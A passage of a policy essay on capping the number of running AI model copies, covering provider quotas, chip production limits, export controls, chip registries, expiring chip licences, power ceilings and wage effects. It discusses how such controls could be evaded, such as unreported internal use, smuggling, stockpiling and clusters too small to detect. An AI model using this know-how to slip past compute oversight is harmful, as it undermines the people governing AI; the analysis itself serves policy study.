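Foreign providers are a more serious problem. In the busy hour described earlier, A turned away demand for 15 million tokens a second. If those customers went to a provider abroad, the country would stay within its cap, but the world would run as many copies as it would without the cap. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI companies could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

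A country acting alone could still require foreign companies to hold a quota before they sell to its residents, and providers already restrict their services by location. The United States can also attach conditions to its chips, as the November rule does for data centres anywhere in the world. Ansari adds that many countries have little influence over how companies train advanced models, so their only real influence may be in regulating how the models are used. None of these measures would reach people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

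### When a developer is its own customer

Internal deployment is hard to check because it produces no customer invoices. Suppose provider A generates 60 million tokens a second for customers and 20 million for its own research agents, but reports only the first number. Its report would still match its invoices. The unreported work would use about 20 megawatts, which would be easy to miss at a company that also uses a lot of electricity for training. Internal use could account for a large share of all running copies, since Li and Bye cautiously assumed that only 20% of AI computing power would serve paying customers.

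Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, arguing that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. A cap could likewise count internal tokens towards the company's quota and require each research team to use a metered account. The chip-time records that Dean and Larsen propose already have a separate entry for internal inference.

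Those measures define what a developer must count, but the developer would still do the counting. If it rents its chips, auditors can use the cloud company's separate records. But the cloud company may be a close partner of the developer, and it has little reason to be strict with one of its largest customers. A developer that owns its data centres controls the chips, the meters and the records, so auditors would need evidence from outside the company, starting with how many chips it has.

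## Limiting copies through chips and data centres

If a regulator can't trust a company's records, it can limit the company's chips, memory or electricity instead. This also limits how many copies the company can run at once, whichever models it uses. The regulator doesn't have to define what counts as a copy or read anyone's data. But the limit also restricts training, research and every other use of the same chips.

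*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, explained earlier why governments could control AI through computing power. It lists four properties that make computing power useful for this. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Governments can keep people from getting chips, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or finished models. Officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate several steps of chip production. The argument covers deployment as well as training, so it also applies to a cap on copies.

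Five kinds of limit are possible:

| Limit | Quantity counted | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production quota | Chips or memory leaving factories | Producing countries | Drafted |
| Export controls | Computing power of chips sold abroad | The United States and some allies | In force |
| Chip registry | Chips at each site | National authorities and international inspectors | Drafted |
| Power ceiling | Megawatts | Energy regulators and local authorities | Hypothetical as a copy cap |
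| Expiring chip licences | Chips with a valid licence | The body that issues licences | Proposed |

### Limiting production

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei has a separate supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

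A production quota could apply to processors, high-bandwidth memory, or the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. A quota on those processors would therefore mostly affect phones, computers and other products, while a quota on the packaging or memory would fall almost entirely on AI.

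If the three memory companies could sell only 290 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory a year, that would be enough for about a million GB300 chips, which have about 290 gigabytes each. Artificial Analysis measured 57.5 coding agents per chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the year's chips could run about 57.5 million agents. Designers could respond with chips that use less of this memory. Cerebras, for example, already builds memory into the processor itself.

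A quota also leaves existing chips in use. The latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power sold to date, so freezing production at that year's level would still increase the total by 60% in the next year, compared with 150% if the trend continued. The number of copies would grow more slowly, but it would stop growing only if chips wore out as fast as factories made new ones.

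*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The coalition's governing council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and quickly building a superintelligence, but it would also slow the growth in the number of running copies.

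### Export controls

Governments already use export controls on a large scale. The US Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence, based largely on their computing power and destination. It has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, then partly loosened them later that year.

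These export controls affect where chips go more than how many exist. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell a chip elsewhere if it can't sell it to a Chinese company, and the chip will run just as many copies there. US policy on H200 exports also protects American customers' supply, which a government trying to limit copies worldwide would have no reason to do. Exporters have to show that sales to China won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to those customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

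According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Controls on manufacturing equipment may reduce the world total more than controls on finished chips, which can be sold to other buyers instead. If China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, its factories make fewer or less powerful chips.

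Smuggling weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. If each performed like an H200, which ran 1.4 coding agents in the Artificial Analysis tests, they could run about 920,000 agents at once.

Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. In late 2024, companies other than the four big designers took about 38% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI notes that this fits reports of Chinese companies stockpiling the memory ahead of US controls. A quota announced a year in advance would give every buyer the same incentive to stockpile.

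### A chip registry

A chip registry records who has which chips and where. It doesn't limit anything by itself, but a regulator needs one to enforce a limit on the chips each owner can use. Under MIRI's draft, every country would have 120 days to find all clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring them into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

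Each country would then submit a list of chip types, quantities and locations, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and use it elsewhere.

National authorities would do much of the searching, with help from sales records, while a technical body set up under the treaty would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues think it would be hard to hide a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At 1.4 agents per chip, an undetected site with 1,000 chips could run about 1,400 coding agents. That is a small number compared with a cap of several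 million, but a thousand such sites could run about 1.4 million agents.

The exemption for small clusters would also allow more copies as chips improved. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Nine H200s fit within that limit and could run about 13 coding agents. Four GB300s also fit and could run 230 at the measured rate, although chips in such a small group would probably do worse than chips in a full rack. Scher and colleagues expect that the treaty's technical body might have to lower the threshold, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

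### What MIRI's draft would still allow

The draft would restrict training much more than inference. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Companies could keep running any number of copies of models that existed when the agreement began. They could also retrain these models with up to 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they see continued access to chips as a reason for countries to join.

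Some of the draft's other powers could still reduce the number of copies. Inspectors could have chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. The technical body could also restrict how fast chips calculate, read their memory or exchange data, to help inspectors distinguish inference from training. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables can prevent large-scale training while allowing inference.

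Limiting chips' memory speed could lead to more running copies, each working more slowly. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, halving calculation speed would halve the rack's maximum output. If memory speed were halved instead, the operator could still reach 667,000 tokens a second by running about 3,500 streams at once rather than 870.

Scher and colleagues put few limits on inference, partly because such limits are harder to enforce. An inspector can detect the training of a new model more easily than prohibited research by an existing one. As of August 2025, they also thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference. They say governments would have to control inference too, with "more invasive measures", if running a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of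 AI research. Models have become much more capable since August 2025, so the same argument may now support limits that the draft doesn't contain.

The draft agreement also depends on cooperation that doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement yet and propose introducing it in stages. In a later reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it could work even if some countries stayed out, provided that its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A copy cap could rely on the same controls, but members would also have to agree on how many copies each could run.

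### Chips that need a licence to keep working

A regulator could enforce a limit without visiting every site if chips stopped working when their licences ran out. In one design, each chip would contain a tamper-resistant meter and a code for checking the regulator's digital signature. The regulator would issue a signed licence for a certain number of operations. The meter would count down as the chip worked, and when it reached zero the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence. The chip wouldn't need a permanent internet connection, and the regulator wouldn't need to see what it was computing.

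Licensing chips comes closest to a direct limit on computing. If two million chips existed and the regulator wanted only one million in use, it could license half of them, or license all of them for half as many operations. It could tighten the limit at the next renewal without seizing any hardware. As with provider quotas, a monthly total of operations wouldn't limit how many copies ran at once, so the licence would also have to restrict the chip's speed.

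MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation among the methods that inspectors could use, though it doesn't require renewable licences. The council could disable chips if it couldn't verify that their owners were complying. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that mechanisms secure enough to deter capable states would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025 and used the same estimate.

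Older chips are another difficulty. Engineers could add controls to some of them, and Scher and colleagues think this might take one or two years if officials already knew where the chips were. But owners of unregistered chips could refuse to install the new software. A licensing system would therefore need a registry first, unless the regulator was willing to wait until newer chips made the old ones unimportant.

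A government that held the signing key could also use it to shut down a rival country's AI services, and a thief could use it to license any number of chips. Requiring signatures from several countries would reduce both risks, but any one of them could then block renewals by refusing to sign.

### Limits on electricity and building

A power ceiling would limit the megawatts that a data centre, or all of a country's data centres, could use for AI. Energy regulators could enforce it with electricity meters, as long as the meters also covered power generated on site. Scher and colleagues propose measuring power to find chips and check what they are doing, but they don't propose a ceiling.

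A limit in megawatts would quickly allow more copies as owners replaced their chips. At the rates Wccftech reported, a 100-megawatt limit would allow about 260,000 coding agents on H200s and 6.1 million on GB300s. Energy efficiency has risen more slowly over the longer term. Epoch AI says leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but it also says efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Even at the lower rate, a fixed limit would allow twice as much computation in under three years, before counting any improvement in memory or software.

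Some places already limit AI's electricity or land use without intending to limit copies. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across 10 states. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

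Electricity grids impose a similar limit. The International Energy Agency's 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

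At the reported rate, a one-year delay to a data centre with a gigawatt of GB300 chips would keep about 61 million coding agents from running there that year. But the developer might build elsewhere, and an existing data centre could run more agents by replacing its chips, without using more land or power. Nobody sets the total number of agents that can run. It depends on which towns vote, where the grid has room and how quickly suppliers can deliver electrical transformers, so it could rise suddenly if one of these obstacles disappeared.

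### How a fixed limit erodes

Any fixed limit on hardware allows more copies at a given level of ability as AI software becomes more efficient. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the computation per token, the same chips can run three times as many copies at the same speed.

Prices are the easiest evidence of this trend to find, but they can exaggerate it. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The fastest declines were recent and might not last. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 did better on the questions at 12 cents per million tokens.

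That is a 312-fold fall in the price per token. Phi 4 has 14 billion parameters and Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion, so Phi 4 would need about 36 times less computation per token. The difference would be smaller if GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token. The remaining price fall, about ninefold or more, must have other causes, such as cheaper chips, fuller batches and lower profit margins. None of these lets a regulator's fixed stock of chips perform more operations at full load.

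Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They measured the cost of completing whole benchmarks, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three a year. To get this figure, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to the cost of running the chips, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

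By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a compute limit set to allow one million copies would allow 3 million after a year. A regulator who mistook Epoch AI's price range for a fall in computation would expect between 9 million and 900 million. Some of the threefold improvement may come from using fewer tokens per task, in which case the chips would run the same number of streams but finish more work. The effect on wages would be the same as if there were more copies.

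Better hardware can further erode the limit, depending on what the limit counts. Li's growth figures for the year to mid-2026 imply that each unit of 8-bit computing power could support about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as many agents as a year earlier. A limit on operations would not capture this gain, because it came from better memory and connections.

The table starts with a limit that allows one million copies of a given ability. The second column assumes that owners must keep the same chips. The third assumes that they can replace them with newer ones as long as the total number of 8-bit operations per second stays the same, so it combines the threefold improvement in algorithms with the 1.8-fold improvement in hardware, for about 5.3-fold growth a year.

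| Years after the limit begins | Same chips | Newer chips with the same total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 3 million | 5.3 million |
| 2 | 9 million | 28 million |
| 3 | 27 million | 150 million |

Both columns assume that recent rates continue, and the hardware rate comes from a single year in which a new generation of chips spread quickly. How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving scores in the highest range on the science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

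A limit on the number of chips would also miss improvements in calculation speed. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPU chips used by Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful.

Owners might use these savings to run better models instead of more copies. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but showed almost no steady decline for the most advanced, mainly because reasoning models were expensive. If owners always ran the most advanced model available, a fixed chip limit might hold the number of copies roughly steady while each copy became more capable. The total amount of work AI could do would then still grow.

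### A limit that tightens every year

A regulator could offset the erosion by reducing the permitted computing power each year. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a limit of one million H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 333,000 after one year, 111,000 after two and 4,100 after five. If owners could also switch to newer chips that supported 1.8 times as many agents per operation, the limit would have to fall to about 190,000 after one year.

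This would leave less computing power for other users of the chips. Suppose that 700,000 of the original million chips run AI agents and 300,000 run scientific simulations whose software isn't improving. A year later, better software allows 233,000 chips to do the agents' work. If the regulator reduces the total to 333,000, only 100,000 are left for science, a cut of two thirds. The regulator could protect the simulations by reducing only the agents' share, which would allow 533,000 chips in total. But it would then have to check which chips were running agents, losing one of the main advantages of limiting hardware.

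The regulator would also need to measure efficiency reliably. It could test each year how much computation the best software needed to complete a fixed set of tasks, and lower the limit accordingly. Companies would have an incentive to hide improvements, because revealing them would reduce their allowance. They would also have to switch off chips they had already paid for while demand was still growing. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of inference, even without a cap.

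MIRI's draft would try to stop the erosion by restricting research into more efficient training and inference, along with the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at recent rates of progress, the smallest cluster that inspectors would need to monitor for dangerous training would shrink to a third of its size each year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

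Scher and colleagues regard restrictions on research as normally a bad idea, but necessary in this case. To enforce them, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this seem feasible. However, a small group with ordinary computers might still find a better algorithm, and anyone could then copy the code as easily as a model's weights.

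## Why running models is harder to limit than training them

MIRI's draft treaty restricts training tightly but leaves most inference unrestricted, partly because inspectors would find limits on inference harder to enforce. Much of the difficulty arises because training and inference need different hardware and organisation.

| | Training a leading model | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
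| Smallest useful installation | Thousands of chips | One server, or one gaming card for a small model |
| Fast links | Between all the chips in the run | Only between chips that share a loaded model |
| Duration | Months, then it ends | As long as the owner has work for it |
| Operators | A few companies | Anyone with the weights and enough chips |

### The smallest useful installation

Ord reports that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on post-training alone for Grok 4. Post-training is the stage in which a developer refines a model that can already predict text. An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If training ran at a third of that speed, eight H100s would need about 600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in the 115 days that Davidson assumed for GPT-4 would take about 15,000 H100s.

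The largest sites are far bigger than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis at around 300,000 H100-equivalents and reports that xAI was aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2. By September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s and drawing more than 600 megawatts.

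Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at 4-bit precision (half a byte per weight). Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, explains in its deployment guide how to run it on a single server with eight H200 chips, which has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. The remaining memory can hold the caches of many running copies.

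Newer models can be larger. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the popular model-serving program vLLM, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. The cloud company Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for a B300 server that can run it. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips, but Northflank, another cloud company, treats that as advice for commercial services, not a minimum. Even 64 chips are a tiny fraction of the number needed to train a leading model.

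### Links between chips

During training, thousands of chips adjust the same set of weights. Groups of chips process different pieces of text, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results before the next step. If the links between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Developers can divide a run between several buildings, but they need very fast links between them or a training method that combines results less often.

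Inference also needs fast links when one copy of a model is spread over several chips, because those chips exchange data for every token. The vLLM team found that network speed can limit how quickly Kimi K3 generates text for each user when it is spread over many chips. But two servers that each hold a complete copy don't need to exchange data with each other. A company could run half its copies in Texas and half in Finland without slowing either half down.

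### Duration

Training ends when the model is finished, but inference continues for as long as people use it. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney say in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) that inference for a leading model often uses much more computing than its training did. They cite a Google report that inference accounted for 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021.

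AI developers run many experiments and train models they never release, so inference doesn't dominate every company's computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

The main difference for enforcement is that inference produces useful work as it runs, while a training run that a government stops halfway leaves the developer with only a partly trained model. If the government shuts down an illegal inference service after six months, the owner keeps six months of finished work. But a service that runs for years has to keep drawing electricity and replacing broken chips, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

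### Who uses the world's chips

Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but many more use chips to run models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In September, it published figures for each developer. The last column below divides those figures by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's main estimate of the computing power in operation at the time.

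| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total. This share depends on how long new chips take to go into operation after they are sold. Epoch AI's total of 16 million is based on a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been in operation, and the five would have used 51%.

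Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but it suggests that smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models use some of it. Other chips are used to generate images, control robots, do biological research or choose what people see on social media. A copy cap that applied only to the five developers could therefore leave more than half of the world's AI chips uncovered, although many of those chips aren't running anything like an AI worker.

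These chips may be in known places and belong to a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which also have many smaller customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator could reach many users through a few cloud companies, using quotas like those described earlier.

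The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In an earlier Epoch AI example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. After two and a half years, they would have about 40%, but computing power outside the two companies would also have grown to more than 11 times its starting amount.

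### How soon strong models become available to everyone

People outside the leading companies also need the weights of a capable model, and they don't have to wait long for them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by comparing each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

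The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Other major releases that Raschka mentions were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true delay could be longer.

Other measures give somewhat different results. On another Artificial Analysis index, the model scored 55 at its launch in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average four months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

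All of these comparisons include models that need at least a full server. Models that fit on a single gaming card take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with an Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests.

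The RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold Kimi K2.6. The card's users depend on developers to fit similar abilities into smaller models. AI Engineer, which organises conferences for programmers, reports a forecast by speaker Ahmad Osman that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, by late 2027. Osman called this forecast conservative.

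If open models keep matching closed ones within a few months, a cap that covered only closed models would soon be out of date, because anyone with a suitable server could run an equally good open model.

### Companies that run their own copies

American companies already run open-weight models in this way. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove and replace. They argued that models would be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

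Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) adds that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

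Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so the committees warned that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. A copy cap that relied on developers' sales records would have the same problem. Alibaba can't report how many tokens Airbnb's copies generate, because it isn't involved in running them.

These services may run only a small number of copies, however. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily replies and summaries took 1,000 output tokens, its models would write about 3,800 tokens a second on average. About 110 copies could do that at 35 tokens a second each, using about 1% of what a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce with Kimi K2.6. Busy hours would need more copies, and reading long calls takes extra computing. Still, a model that is important to a large company can add little to a national total of several million copies.

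Many other companies use open-weight models through a provider, which can count their tokens. In July, OODA Loop cited a report that Chinese models accounted for nearly 60% of US companies' token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the figure shows that the use of open-weight models isn't always private and uncounted.

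The committees were worried about security and dependence on China, and did not propose limiting the number of copies. Their main remedy is for American developers to offer better open-weight models. This would not help anyone count copies, because companies could run those models on their own servers just as easily.

### Scattered chips and cheap weights

Ord expects greater use of inference to reduce the need for huge data centres, because companies can spread inference over many sites. More companies could then supply the computing. He thinks these changes would make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

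He also expects the weights to matter less. In his example, developers stop increasing training compute at about the level of GPT-5 and use 100 times as much inference instead. Someone who stole a model would avoid the cost of training it but would still pay for inference. A task that takes an hour on Runpod's server for Kimi K3 costs about $72. With 100 times as much inference, it would cost about $7,200, whether the owner had developed, downloaded or stolen the weights. Open-weight models would also be less useful to people without many chips.

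A cap on chips could therefore limit the total work that AI does even if everyone had the weights, but finding all the chips would be difficult. Ord notes an important exception for people who want very good results on only a few tasks, such as getting information that could help them make a biological weapon. They need little hardware in total, and they have more models to choose from because extra inference can bring a weaker model up to the required level.

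### How much hardware a lone copy wastes

Spreading inference over many sites is efficient only if each site has enough work. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, a single stream with an 8,000-token prompt gets about 1,150 tokens a second, while a full rack produces 667,000. A copy running alone therefore uses less than 0.2% of the rack's capacity, because the chips spend almost all their time reading the model's weights, and hundreds of other streams could share each read.

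One copy doesn't need a whole rack, but a smaller installation doesn't remove the problem. Eight of the rack's chips have enough memory to hold the model, and together they have a ninth of the rack's speed. The table applies Epoch AI's formula to eight-chip servers and compares the number of chips needed to produce 35 million tokens a second, the output of a million copies at 35 tokens a second each.

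| Streams on each server | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, whole server | Chips needed for 35 million tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 127 | 1,270 | 220,000 |
| 100 | 121 | 12,100 | 23,000 |
| 870 | 85 | 74,000 | 3,800 |

If every copy had its own server, the work would take 2.2 million chips, nearly two thirds of the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Servers running as many copies as they can hold could do the same work with 3,800 chips.

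The real gap is probably smaller, though still very large. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, so a server running one stream doesn't have to read them all each time. But the fixed delay at each step, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 milliseconds, limits that stream to about 200 tokens a second, or perhaps 600 with speculative decoding.

The vLLM team's tests of Kimi K3 gave speeds in the same range. A single stream on 16 GB300 chips ran at 118 tokens a second, or 370 with speculative decoding. Epoch AI's more realistic estimate for a full rack is 400,000 tokens a second, or about 44,000 for every eight chips. Even if lone copies of Kimi K2.6 ran at 370 tokens a second on eight chips each, they would need about 120 times as many chips as full servers to produce the same output.

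The waste also makes private copies expensive. Running one stream of Kimi K3 nonstop on Runpod's server at 370 tokens a second would cost about $54 per million output tokens. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, plus a charge for input. A company that wants a lot of work done cheaply therefore has a strong reason to use a shared service, where a regulator can count tokens.

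This argument applies to scattering single copies but not to scattering full servers, because a server with 870 streams is as efficient in a small building as in a large one. But its operator needs hundreds of tasks at a time for every server, from customers or from its own staff and agents.

### A few hidden copies or a hidden workforce

A government would find it much harder to stop someone from secretly running a few copies of a model than millions of them. Someone with a gaming graphics card can run a small model at home, and someone with one server can run a much stronger one. Even a nearly perfect cap would probably miss these copies, because finding them would require inspecting ordinary computers, as Hanson warned about for emulations.

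Those few copies could still be dangerous. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American AI developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

A large workforce of agents needs much more hardware. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million coding agents would need about 17,400 GB300 chips. That equals roughly 44,000 H100s, about three times the 15,000 in the training example. Ten million agents would need about 440,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Project Rainier had at the end of 2025.

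The chips running AI agents could be spread across many places, unlike those in a training run. Scher and colleagues thought that inspectors would struggle to find clusters smaller than 100 H100-equivalents. But ten million agents would fill about 4,400 clusters of that size. If inspectors had only a 1% chance of finding each one in a year, they would still expect to find 44. The servers would draw about 340 megawatts in total, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1.94 kilowatts per GB300 chip. The owner would also have to buy all the chips and send work to every site. A chip registry would make such large purchases easier to notice, especially if it began before the owner had acquired the chips.

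Millions of copies could also run outside a cap without anyone organising them. People who bought gaming cards for other reasons may not care that running a single copy uses the hardware inefficiently. If ten million of them each ran one small model, no provider would count those copies. The copies would be weaker than the best models, and no single company could direct them all. A government mainly worried about one company controlling a vast AI workforce could leave them alone, but one that wanted to limit the total supply of AI labour could not.

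## What a limit would do to wages, prices and power

Hanson argues that unlimited copying pushes the price of work down to the cost of hardware. A binding cap on copies would stop the price from falling that far, because nobody could legally run another copy. But AI copies earn no wages, so the extra money would go to whoever holds the right to run them. Whether a cap protected people's incomes would therefore depend on who held that right.

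### Who gets the extra money

The invented example of the emulated lawyers also works for AI. In the example, a million human lawyers share $50 million an hour of clients' spending, and the hardware for one AI copy costs $1 an hour. The example assumes that a copy does the same work as a human lawyer, and that the human lawyers keep working however little they earn.

| AI copies allowed | Price of an hour's legal work | Price minus hardware cost | Total for quota holders, per hour |
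|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | – | – |
| 1 million | $25 | $24 | $24 million |
| 4 million | $10 | $9 | $36 million |
| 9 million | $5 | $4 | $36 million |
| No limit | $1 | $0 | $0 |

With a cap of four million copies, five million lawyers share the $50 million, so an hour's work sells for $10. Each copy costs $1 to run, and competitors can't drive the price down to that level because they can't start more copies. Economists call the remaining $9 a rent, meaning a return above what it takes to get someone to do the work.

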